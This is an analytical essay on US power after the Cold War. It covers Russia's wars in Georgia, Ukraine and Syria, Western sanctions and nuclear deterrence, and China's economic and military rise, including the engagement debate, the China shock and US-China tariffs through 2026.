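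Russian officials had made most of the complaints in Putin's 2007 Munich speech before, and Western listeners reacted mainly to his assertive delivery, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Tenth Anniversary of Putin's Munich Speech* (2017). Kozaryn's *World Much More Complex Than During Cold War, Gates Says* (2007) reported that Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, replied the next day that "One Cold War was quite enough" and accepted an invitation to Russia. Gates's light tone became the official American line for the next year, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Sergei Ivanov's Strategic Breakthrough* (2008), so Putin faced no penalty for publicly challenging the United States.

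At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, George W. Bush wanted to offer Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, the usual first step towards joining. Germany, France and some smaller members refused, arguing that neither country was ready and that the offer could antagonise Russia (Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day*). The leaders compromised by declaring that both countries "will become members", but gave no date. Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, called this a "100-percent guarantee, at least formally" (RFE/RL's *NATO*).

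The compromise was probably worse than either a firm yes or a firm no. It gave Russia a reason to act before the two countries joined, while NATO had no duty to defend them. Putin had already written to the leaders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s, to assure them of his support. Bush supported Ukraine's membership, but barely 30 percent of Ukrainians then favoured joining NATO.

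### Georgia, 2008

A European Union inquiry concluded that the war began on the night of 7 August 2008 with a Georgian artillery attack on Tskhinvali, the capital of South Ossetia, but that years of provocations and military threats had led up to it (Civil.ge, *EU-Funded Report on August War*). Georgia insisted that a Russian invasion was already under way. Russian troops routed the Georgian army and stopped a short drive from Tbilisi, Georgia's capital.

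Bush and his aides considered bombing the Roki Tunnel, through which Russian troops were arriving, but decided against it (History News Network's *U.S. pondered military use in Georgia*). They flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq, sent humanitarian supplies and proposed $1 billion in aid. Bush also shelved a civilian nuclear agreement with Russia, and NATO suspended its regular meetings with Russian officials. Brookings' *George W. Bush Was Tough on Russia?* says the American sanctions had "little resonance in Moscow".

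Investors pulled money out of Russia that autumn, but they were pulling out of most emerging markets by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the war caused. NATO resumed the meetings in 2009, and Barack Obama revived the nuclear agreement in 2010 as part of a "reset" of relations. Russia recognised both regions as independent states and kept troops in them. Moscow could reasonably conclude that the United States would not fight for a partner outside NATO and that any penalties would fade within two years. The American Interest's *Georgia Postbellum* (2009) complained that Washington had got "way too far out on its skis" in backing Georgia.

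### Crimea and the Donbas, 2014

In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, under pressure from Russia, dropped a planned agreement with the European Union. Protests drove him from office in February 2014. Within days, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia staged a referendum and annexed the peninsula on 18 March. It then armed separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, and sent in its own troops that summer when the separatists were losing.

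de Waal (2015), in *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, warned against rewriting the history of the Georgian war to fit Ukraine. The difference matters here, because no Ukrainian attack preceded the seizure of Crimea.

Obama froze the assets of Putin's associates, and the other G8 members suspended Russia. In July the United States restricted long-term lending to large Russian banks and oil companies. The EU imposed similar restrictions after separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner with a Russian missile, killing 298 people. Obama sent Ukraine trainers and radars but no weapons, because he feared that Russia could always send more. Donald Trump approved the first anti-tank missiles in December 2017.

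The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that sanctions and Russia's retaliatory import bans had initially cost Russia 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. A collapse in oil prices did more harm. But in 2015 several European companies agreed to help Russia's state gas company build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines to Germany, which suggested that Europe would keep buying Russian gas whatever happened in Ukraine. Russia had also taken Crimea with almost no fighting, and Putin may have inferred that Ukrainians would not fight. That would have been a mistake, because Ukraine spent the eight years after losing Crimea rebuilding its army.

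### Syria, 2015

On 30 September 2015 Russia began bombing the opponents of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, whose army was losing a civil war. Obama predicted a quagmire. But the United States was bombing Islamic State in the same country, so his government agreed with Russia on procedures to keep their aircraft apart.

A few dozen Russian aircraft, together with Iranian-backed militias on the ground, were enough to keep Assad in power for nine years. Russia suffered losses, including an airliner that Islamic State bombed over Egypt, killing 224 people, but it did not get bogged down. It also learned that it could use force freely in Syria as long as it stayed away from American troops. When Russian mercenaries and Syrian fighters attacked a post with American soldiers in it in February 2018, American aircraft and artillery killed scores of the attackers.

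### Ukraine, 2022

By December 2021 Russia had about 100,000 soldiers near Ukraine. It demanded that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership and pull allied forces back to their 1997 positions. Joe Biden refused both demands but offered talks on missiles and military exercises. He also published American intelligence about the invasion plans, threatened severe sanctions and said he would not send troops to fight. Putin invaded on 24 February 2022.

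The American response was far larger than in 2008 or 2014. Congress approved about $175 billion in war-related spending by April 2024, part of it to restock American forces and pay for deployments in Europe. Ukraine held Kyiv in 2022 and later that year recovered most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. In September 2022 Putin announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled.

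After returning to office, Trump briefly stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence in March 2025. That summer he began selling American weapons to European governments to pass on to Ukraine.

### How a weaker state could change borders

Russia only needed to be stronger than the United States at one place on its own border, for long enough to take the ground. Many of the soldiers who seized Crimea were already there, at the naval base Russia leased in Sevastopol. An American force would have had to cross an ocean, borrow bases from nervous allies and fight within range of Russian air defences, in what Posen called a contested zone.

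Russia also cared more than the United States about the outcome in Ukraine. Obama told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in 2016 that Ukraine was a core interest for Russia but not for the United States, and would be vulnerable to Russian domination whatever Washington did. Russia has accepted heavy casualties to pursue that interest. Ukraine's general staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October 2026 alone (Cole 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). That figure may well be too high, since it is an army's count of its enemy's losses. But the United States had about 60,000 killed and wounded in Afghanistan and Iraq over twenty years, and that was enough to turn its voters against both wars.

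Energy gave Russia influence over America's allies, and the threat of a cut-off made Europe cautious for years. Gates had warned in Munich about Russia's "temptation to use energy resources for political coercion", as the NZ Herald reported. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports. After the invasion it cut most pipeline deliveries, and European prices briefly rose to more than ten times their usual level. Government subsidies for bills, a mild winter and liquefied gas shipped from the United States helped Europe cope. The cuts pushed Russia's best customers to find other suppliers, and by 2025 its share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 13 percent.

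### What the nuclear threats prevented

Any direct war with Russia risked nuclear retaliation, and Putin kept reminding the West of this. On the day of the invasion he warned anyone who interfered of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he put his nuclear forces on a special alert. In September 2022, while his army was retreating, he promised to defend Russian territory with every available means and added that he was not bluffing.

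The threats almost certainly helped keep American troops out of Ukraine. Biden refused to send them or to enforce a ban on Russian flights there, and said that fighting Russia directly would mean a third world war. The threats did not stop weapons deliveries, though they probably delayed some.

| What the United States allowed | Decision |
|---|---|
| HIMARS precision rocket launchers | June 2022 |
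| Patriot air defence missiles | December 2022 |
| Abrams tanks | January 2023 |
| F-16 fighters from European allies | August 2023 |
| American weapons fired at targets just inside Russia | May 2024 |
| Longer-range ATACMS missiles fired into Russia | November 2024 |

Nuclear risk was one reason for the delays, and American officials often cited escalation, but stocks were also short and pilots needed training. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops near Kherson. The troops withdrew across the Dnipro that November, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. In August 2024 Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, using some Western vehicles, and Russia responded with conventional forces.

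This record does not prove that the threats were a bluff, because the United States never joined the fighting, which was the step most likely to provoke a nuclear response. Deterrence also protected NATO. Western weapons reached Ukraine through depots in Poland and Romania, and Russia did not bomb them until they had crossed the border.

### Sanctions instead of soldiers

Biden had hoped that economic power could partly substitute for military force. Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's $640 billion in reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and banned exports of advanced chips. The freeze was a surprise. Russia had built up its reserves partly to withstand sanctions, but it held much of the money in euros, dollars and other Western currencies that only Western institutions could pay out.

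The threat of sanctions failed to deter the invasion, and the sanctions did not force a withdrawal. The IMF forecast in April 2022 that Russian output would fall by 8.5 percent that year, but it fell by little more than 1 percent. Russia's central bank doubled interest rates to 20 percent and limited transfers abroad, and high energy prices sustained export revenue. Russia still imported chips and machinery through Turkey, Central Asia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, at higher prices. Growth passed 4 percent a year in 2023 and 2024 as military spending rose.

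In March 2022, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only about 40 imposed sanctions. China became the main source of Russia's imports. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war but was soon getting more than a third of its imported oil from Russia, at a discount. Washington wanted India as a partner against China, so it was slow to punish India.

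Western governments designed the oil price cap to reduce Russia's oil income while keeping its oil on the market, because a shortage would have raised prices everywhere. From December 2022, shipping, insurance and finance companies in the participating countries could handle Russian crude sold to third countries only if the price was $60 a barrel or less. Russia responded by using a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and little or no Western insurance.

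Suppose, for illustration, that the world price is $80 a barrel and the cap is $44. A buyer of uncapped Russian oil might demand a $15 discount, and the shadow tanker might add $5 in costs, leaving Russia with $60, or $16 more than it would earn by obeying the cap. The example shows why a lower cap achieves little unless Western governments also act against the tankers, and why evasion is more profitable when oil is expensive.

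In July 2026 the EU froze its oil price cap at $44 for a year, to prevent an automatic increase after conflict in the Middle East had raised prices (The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026)). Its members took weeks to agree, and Greece won an exemption for ships carrying Russian Arctic gas, Bulgaria kept the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the blacklist, and Portugal and France blocked a ban on Russian fish. In November the EU added 113 people and organisations to its lists, and the European Commission proposed another package, aimed partly at banks, refineries and the shadow fleet (Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions* (2026)).

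The frozen reserves have caused similar trouble. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, whose government fears having to repay it if Russia wins in court. The EU tried to lend the assets to Ukraine in 2025 but failed, and borrowed €90 billion in its own name instead. It was still divided over the assets in December 2026, according to *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia.

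Sanctions have done better at wearing Russia down. ABC News' *Russia's wartime economy faces long-term erosion from debt and military spending* (2026) reports that the government forecast growth of 0.6 percent for 2026. By July the budget deficit was 2.8 percent of annual output, almost twice the original target for the whole year, and the government was paying up to 17 percent interest on its bonds. Military spending and Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries caused some of this strain. Economists still saw no imminent crisis, partly because the American war with Iran had raised the price of Russia's oil. Kolyandr (2026), in *Russlands Kriegswirtschaft*, thinks Russia could pay for the war for years by mortgaging more of its future.

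### The dispute over causes

The political scientist John Mearsheimer blamed Washington and its allies in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014). He argued that NATO enlargement, EU expansion and Western support for Ukrainian democracy together threatened to turn Ukraine into a Western stronghold. Great powers, he wrote, do not tolerate a rival alliance on their borders, and the United States would react the same way if China tried to bring Canada or Mexico into one. Some of the best evidence for his view came from William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, who warned in February 2008 that Ukrainian membership in NATO was the brightest of red lines for the whole Russian elite, not just for Putin.

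Michael McFaul, a later US ambassador to Russia, replied that Russian policy had changed for domestic reasons. He recalled that NATO enlargement had hardly come up in Obama's meetings with Russian leaders during the reset, and said Putin turned hostile after protests against his rule in 2011 and 2012. In *What Putin Fears Most* (2022), McFaul and Robert Person argued that a successful democracy in Ukraine would show Russians that they could have democracy too. Others see Russian policy as an imperial project. In a July 2021 essay, Putin called Russians and Ukrainians one people, and a year later he compared himself to Peter the Great taking back Russian land.

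Both sides of the debate over NATO expansion can explain why Russia attacked Georgia and Ukraine. NATO had promised both countries membership, but both had also been part of Moscow's empire and had removed Moscow-friendly or corrupt leaders through street protests. Other evidence separates the explanations better. Ukraine was legally non-aligned when Russia took Crimea, and in March 2022 it offered to become permanently neutral. The talks failed for disputed reasons, including Russian demands for a much smaller Ukrainian army and a veto over help from Ukraine's guarantors. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, the alliance's land border with Russia more than doubled, yet Russia moved troops away from Finland to fight in Ukraine.

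Mearsheimer can rightly answer that Ukraine matters much more to Russia than Finland does, but much of the reason is history and identity, which brings his argument closer to his critics'. NATO enlargement probably made a clash more likely, and the Bucharest promise was a serious mistake. But enlargement does not explain why Putin annexed five Ukrainian regions and denied that Ukrainians were a separate people.

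Putin also says the West broke its word. On 9 February 1990, James Baker, the American secretary of state, told Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch to the east" if a united Germany stayed in it. West German leaders said similar things. President George H. W. Bush soon dropped the formula because it would have left East Germany outside NATO's protection. The treaty on German unification, signed that September, kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany but did not limit which other countries could join NATO.

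Historians disagree about whether the United States promised the Soviets not to enlarge NATO. Mark Kramer argued in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) that the talks concerned only Germany. Joshua Shifrinson replied in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that diplomats often rely on informal assurances, and that American officials had led the Soviets to expect that NATO would not expand. The records support Shifrinson's account of the impression Gorbachev received, but Gorbachev never got a written assurance and later said that NATO's wider expansion had not come up.

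In Munich, Putin asked what had happened to assurances given "after the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact", the Soviet-led alliance. As evidence, he cited a speech that NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, gave in May 1990, more than a year before the pact dissolved. Wörner was talking about where NATO would station troops in Germany. Whatever the Soviet Union heard in 1990, Russia promised in writing in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders.

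### The war at the end of 2026

Russia lost more territory than it gained in both September and October 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank cited by Cole. Ukraine counted more than 40,000 Russian casualties in October for the fourth month in a row, more than Russia was recruiting each month. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), from an independent analyst's newsletter, judged it very likely that the autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. But Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November either, and Russia was bombing Kyiv daily.

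American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. A Ukrainian delegate said afterwards that a deal was possible before the New Year (Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026)). The meeting produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, and on 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round that year (Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026)). YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026) reports that Russia wanted to discuss NATO's return to its 1997 positions before a ceasefire. YAC News is a little-known outlet, but Russia made the same demand before the invasion.

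European governments were not at the Abu Dhabi talks but expect to join the next round. Nowakowsky (2026) reports in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* that they have drafted a plan with separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring and security guarantees, and with sanctions that would snap back. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that Senator Chris Coons left a briefing in Washington with the impression that Trump's envoys "don't have a plan" for ending the war.

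### A weaker Russia and a larger NATO

The opposite reading is that these wars show Russian weakness more than American decline. Russia expected to take Kyiv in days and is still fighting for towns in the Donbas almost five years later. Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, drove much of the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol with missiles and drone boats. In December 2024 rebels overthrew Assad in less than two weeks while Russia was too busy in Ukraine to save him. Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of neutrality or non-alignment to join NATO. The United States helped cause these setbacks for Russia without sending its own army, and spent much less than it had in Afghanistan or Iraq.

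This argument is largely persuasive, especially against the view that Russia was becoming America's equal. But Ukrainians did the fighting, and Russia still occupies about a fifth of their country. Washington could help inflict heavy losses on Russia, but it has not been able to undo the conquest at a risk it was willing to take. NATO has also grown only in places where Russia had not used force. More than eighteen years after the Bucharest summit, neither Ukraine nor Georgia is a member, and in 2024 Georgia's government suspended its talks on joining the European Union.

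## China's rise inside the American-led economy

China became a far stronger rival to the United States than Russia did, mostly by trading with America and its allies. At market exchange rates, the Chinese economy grew from about 6 percent of the size of America's in 1990 to about 76 percent in 2021. The United States helped by opening its market and letting American companies invest in China, but Chinese policy mattered at least as much.

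### What China did for itself

From 1979, Deng Xiaoping's government let farming households work their own plots and sell what they grew above a quota. The grain harvest rose by a third between 1978 and 1984. Farms then needed fewer workers, and many people found jobs in small businesses that towns and villages set up. These businesses employed 28 million people in 1978 and 135 million in 1996. In 1980, China opened four coastal zones where foreign companies could bring in parts and ship out finished goods with little tax. In the late 1990s, the government closed or sold thousands of loss-making state companies, and more than 25 million workers lost their jobs.

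China paid for most of its own investment. By 2008 households, companies and the government together saved about half of the country's income, and state banks lent much of these savings at low interest rates to build factories, roads and power stations. Foreign companies provided less than a fifth of investment even in the mid-1990s, when their share was highest.

China also started with a better educated population than many other poor countries. About two-thirds of its adults could read in 1982, compared with about 40 percent in India. China's universities admitted about 1 million students in 1998 and 6 million in 2008.

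The effect of industrial policy is harder to judge. In 2004 the railway ministry required European and Japanese manufacturers to share their designs with Chinese companies to win orders for high-speed trains. China went on to build the largest high-speed network in the world. But the state also wasted a great deal of money on industries that never became competitive.

China's economy grew by more than 9 percent a year on average between 1979 and 2001, the year China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), so membership cannot have started the boom. Access to American customers was not enough by itself to produce such growth. Mexico has had a free-trade agreement with the United States since 1994, on better terms than China ever got, but its economy has grown by less than 3 percent a year.

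### What the American-led economy added

Few people in a poor country can afford what a modern factory makes. Exports gave Chinese factories customers in rich countries and earned the dollars to pay for foreign machinery. China's exports rose from $266 billion in 2001 to $1.4 trillion in 2008. The United States bought roughly a fifth of them directly.

The United States had charged China its normal tariffs since 1980, but the president had to renew this status every year and Congress could overturn the renewal. Without renewal, the average tariff would have jumped from about 4 percent to more than 30 percent. Any company considering a factory in China to supply American shops had to allow for that risk. In 2000 Congress voted to make the normal tariffs permanent once China joined the WTO. American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed, but the risk of a sudden increase largely disappeared.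 In return for membership, China cut its own tariffs and opened more industries to foreign companies.

By 2005 companies wholly or partly owned by foreigners produced more than half of China's exports. Most of the foreign investment came from Hong Kong, Taiwan and other parts of Asia, and less than a tenth came from the United States. In some industries foreign companies needed a Chinese partner. General Motors, for example, could own no more than half of the carmaker it founded with a Shanghai state company in 1997. The partner learned how to run a modern car plant, and so did many local suppliers.

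Chinese companies licensed some foreign technology and stole some. In 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China forced companies to hand over technology and stole trade secrets by hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). Nobody has a reliable figure for how much this added to Chinese growth. Stolen designs save years of research, but only if a company has engineers who can work from them.

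Many Chinese engineers had studied abroad. Deng began sending students to the United States in 1978, and about 370,000 Chinese were studying there in 2019. The United States also gained a lot from this, since 92 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2002 were still in the country five years later.

China also relied on sea lanes that the US Navy kept open. It has been a net importer of oil since 1993, and about half of the oil it imports comes from the Middle East. The protection cost China nothing, but Chinese leaders worried that the same navy could cut off their oil in a war. The two countries still share an interest in open sea lanes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told Xi Jinping in November 2026 that both of them wanted energy to flow through the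 Strait of Hormuz.

### The arithmetic of catching up

China could grow quickly because it started so far behind. At the end of the Cold War, its output per person was one seventy-fifth of America's (Mearsheimer 2021, *The Inevitable Rivalry*). A country that poor can grow by adopting machinery and methods that richer countries spent decades developing, which economists call catch-up growth.

If China grows by 10 percent a year and the United States by 3 percent, the ratio of China's economy to America's rises each year by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.068. At that rate, the ratio doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.068, or about ten and a half years. Starting from 6 percent, four doublings would bring China's economy to 96 percent of the size of America's in about 42 years.

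The ratio in dollars also depends on prices and the exchange rate:

| Year | China's GDP as a share of America's, at market exchange rates |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 7% |
| 1990 | 6% |
| 2001 | 13% |
| 2008 | 31% |
| 2021 | 76% |
| 2025 | 63% |
| 2026 (projected) | 65% |

In the 1980s China's economy grew by about 9 percent a year, yet it shrank slightly relative to America's in dollar terms because the yuan fell from 1.5 to 4.8 per dollar. Between 2001 and 2008 its size relative to America's more than doubled, because the yuan rose and Chinese prices rose faster than American ones.

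Since 2021, prices and the exchange rate have again lowered China's output relative to America's in dollar terms. China's real output rose by about 20 percent between 2021 and 2025 and America's by about 11 percent, which alone would have raised China's output from 76 to about 82 percent of America's. But American prices rose by about 17 percent while Chinese prices barely changed, which reduced the share to 70 percent. The yuan also lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar, which reduced it to 63 percent. Statistics Times (2026), using IMF figures, put China's output in 2025 at $19.4 trillion, $11.2 trillion behind the United States. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives 2026 projections of $20.7 trillion for China and $31.8 trillion for the United States.

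China's output has kept growing since 2021, even though its GDP in dollars has fallen relative to America's. Inflation raised American GDP in dollars without giving the country more ships or factories. But China's real growth has also slowed. A property crash began in 2021, the population has been shrinking since 2022, and there is less left to copy. IMF projections reported by StatisticsTimes put 2026 growth at 4.16 percent for China and 2.10 percent for the United States. At those rates, China's GDP would match America's in about 22 years if relative prices and the exchange rate stayed the same.

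Forecasts over such periods depend heavily on their assumptions. Mearsheimer calculated that if China had 3.7 times America's population in 2050 and half America's income per person, its economy would be 1.8 times as large as America's. The China specialist Andrew Nathan doubted that China would reach even half of American income per person by then, in one of the replies to Mearsheimer collected in *A Rival of America's Making?* (Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues, 2022).

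### Why Washington did not stop it

Most American officials did not want to stop China from growing, because they expected a richer China to become freer. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, George H. W. Bush argued that economic incentives made democracy "inexorable". In 2000, Bill Clinton told supporters of Chinese freedom to back the trade agreement. This hope had some basis, since South Korea and Taiwan had become democracies after decades of fast growth. But unlike China, they depended on American protection. Wang (2018), in *Did America Get China Wrong?*, agreed with two American critics of the policy that the United States had always overestimated its ability to determine China's course.

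Companies also pushed for trade with China. In 1993 Clinton made normal tariffs on Chinese goods conditional on progress in human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later, under heavy pressure from business and with little progress to show for it. Mearsheimer recounts that the head of the US Chamber of Commerce described its campaign to get China into the WTO as a "nonstop lobbying blitz". Labour unions fought hard against making normal tariffs permanent, but the House of Representatives approved the change by a margin of 40 votes.

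The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq can explain only why Washington was slow to react to China's rise after 2001, because Congress had voted for permanent trade status for China a year before the September 2001 attacks. George W. Bush had called China a "strategic competitor" during his campaign, but after the attacks he wanted its help against terrorism. The Pentagon still kept forces in East Asia partly as a check on China and moved a larger share there from the mid-2000s, according to The National Interest's *The Chinese Century?*.

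American allies would probably have refused to restrict ordinary trade with China, and they could have sold it most of the goods that American companies withheld. Washington had more influence over their arms sales. In 2005 the European Union shelved a plan to lift the arms embargo it had imposed after Tiananmen, largely because the United States objected. But in 2015 Britain joined China's new development bank even though Washington opposed it, and other European governments followed.

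China's neighbours had more to fear from it, but mainly once it had grown strong. Mearsheimer predicted in *Better to Be Godzilla than Bambi* (2004) that most of them, including India, Japan, Russia and Vietnam, would join the United States in containing a powerful China. Japan and India have moved in that direction, while Russia has moved closer to Beijing. Even where he was right, China's neighbours had little reason to help slow it down in the early 1990s, when American trade restrictions would have hurt it most.

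### Was engagement a blunder?

"Engagement" was the American policy of helping China grow richer and bringing it into international institutions. Mearsheimer called it possibly the worst strategic blunder any country had made in recent history. He argued that after the Cold War the United States should have offered China harsher terms of trade, kept it out of the WTO, limited investment and strictly controlled exports of advanced technology. He thought China would still have risen, but much later, and would have been too weak to try to dominate Asia.

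In RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022), the political scientist Michael Mazarr replied that stifling China was never feasible. Few people in the 1990s saw China as an imminent threat, so a president would have had to impose large costs on American companies, and keep hundreds of millions of Chinese people poor, because of a forecast. Mazarr also quoted a 2014 essay in which Mearsheimer himself wrote that because China could not be isolated economically, the United States could not slow its growth "in any meaningful way". China's economy was much larger in 2014 than in 1991, so Mearsheimer could reasonably say that an opportunity had passed. But his argument that other countries would fill the gap left by the United States applied in 1991 too.

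John Ikenberry, the best-known defender of the American-led order, accepted in his reply to Mearsheimer that engagement had failed to make China liberal. He argued that engagement was part of a wider policy that had gained the United States allies and wealth, and that it would have lost both by containing China. He thought the mistake was letting China enjoy the benefits of the system without accepting more of its rules. Mearsheimer answered that Ikenberry could not call containment impossible and also claim that the United States had mixed containment with engagement.

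As a rough estimate, if containment had cut Chinese growth from 10 percent to 8 percent a year for 20 years, the economy would have ended up 31 percent smaller. If China then grew at 5 percent a year, it would have needed about seven and a half years to make up the difference. If containment had cut growth to 6 percent, the delay would have been about 15 years.

Mearsheimer is right that many supporters of engagement hardly considered what would happen if China became rich and stayed authoritarian. But the larger delay would have required most rich countries to cooperate for two decades, which was very unlikely. Washington could more realistically have tightened technology controls and punished theft sooner, which would probably have delayed China's military progress more than its economic growth.

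The defenders of engagement also point to the benefits of growth for people in China. The former diplomat Susan Thornton credited engagement with much of the fall in the world's rate of extreme poverty, from 36 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2015. Mearsheimer agreed that this was a great achievement but said it had little to do with American security.

### The China shock

The trade hurt some Americans badly. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed with Chinese goods, such as furniture towns, with those whose industries did not. To separate the effect of China's own growth from domestic causes of rising imports, such as a change in what Americans wanted to buy, they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict which American places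 would face the most competition. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

A 2016 study by Daron Acemoglu, Brendan Price and their co-authors estimated that the United States lost 2 to 2.4 million jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, about a million of them in manufacturing. American manufacturing lost nearly 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, so automation and the recession after 2008 must have mattered too.

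Most economists had expected displaced workers to move or find other jobs fairly quickly, but many workers did not. In 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment and incomes in the affected places were still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after Chinese competition had stopped intensifying.

Their method compares how different places did, so it misses gains that the whole country shared, such as cheaper goods. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found in 2019 that growing American exports had created nearly enough jobs to make up for those lost to Chinese imports. But the new jobs were mostly in other places, so they did little to help people like furniture workers in North Carolina who had lost theirs.

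The losses also affected politics. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and so the presidency, if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. The margins in those states were so small that many other things could have changed the result. Still, Trump had campaigned against trade with China, and he began raising tariffs in 2018.

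### How wealth became military power

Growth let China build up its forces without the military burden that had strained the Soviet economy. China has spent about 2 percent of its GDP or less on defence in most years since 1990. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, calculated in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that China's military spending in 2023 was 32 percent of America's. This comparison understates what China gets for its money, because soldiers' pay and many other costs are lower there. China can also keep most of its forces near home, while the United States spreads its own around the world.

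When Clinton sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996, China had no good way to threaten them. It has since built anti-ship ballistic missiles with ranges of about 1,500 and 4,000 kilometres. To sink a carrier with one, China would have to find and track the ship with satellites, aircraft or radars, send its position to the launcher, and guide the warhead to a target that has moved since launch. The Americans could interfere at any step by jamming signals, using decoys or shooting the missile down, and nobody has tried such an attack in a war. But a missile costs a tiny fraction of the $13 billion the United States paid for its newest carrier, so China can afford to fire many at once.

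Airfields are much easier targets because they do not move. American fighters would have to fly from a small number of bases in Japan and on Guam, all within range of Chinese missiles. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range missiles. Until 2019, a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having similar land-based missiles, but China never signed it.

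China bought 12 quiet diesel-electric submarines from Russia between the mid-1990s and 2006 and learned to build better ones of its own. It now has about 60 submarines, most of them still diesel-electric. These have to come near the surface regularly to run their engines, but they can be hard to find in the shallow, noisy waters around Taiwan. American nuclear submarines are still better in the open ocean.

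Foreign customers of Chinese shipyards helped pay for China's military power. China built less than 5 percent of the world's commercial shipping tonnage in 1999 and more than half in 2023, when the United States built about 0.1 percent. Some Chinese yards build container ships for foreign owners, even Taiwanese ones, alongside warships for the navy, and the commercial orders pay for docks and keep skilled workers employed. By 2024 China had more than 370 warships and submarines, while the United States had just under 300. American ships are larger on average, and the US Navy has eleven carriers to China's three, but China could replace its losses much faster in a long war.

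In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth argued that modern weapons had become so complex that a rising economy could no longer turn wealth into military power as quickly as earlier ones had. They were right about global power, since China still has no network of bases comparable to America's. But China has needed much less to change the military balance near its own coast. Lind lists its stealth fighters, its satellite network, which is second in size only to America's, and its greatly expanded nuclear arsenal, and concludes that the United States would now have great difficulty using its forces effectively in a war in East Asia. Posen's "contested zones" now extend far out to sea in the western Pacific.

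It is uncertain how well China would fight. Its army last fought a war in 1979, and its leaders worry that the long peace has weakened it, a problem they call "peace disease". Xi has also removed several commanders of the missile force since 2023. An invasion of Taiwan would require ships, aircraft and troops to work together on a scale that China has never attempted.

### Tariffs and rare earths

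By 2018 the United States had stopped treating China's growth as good for both countries. Donald Trump put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and China retaliated with tariffs on $110 billion of American goods. In a 2020 deal, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it had in 2017, but it fell 60 percent short. Joe Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs, added some of his own, and restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

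The Congressional Research Service has estimated the average tariff each country charged the other:

| Date | American tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on American goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 2019 | 19% | 21% |
| March 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| April 2025, at the peak | 164% | 146% |
| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| February 2026 | 34% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 36.5% | 31% |

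These averages do not account for many exemptions. The United States collected tariffs equal to 22.8 percent of the value of Chinese imports in August 2026, according to USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate?*. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated July 13, 2026)* (2026) put the rate for May at 23.4 percent, the highest for any major trading partner.

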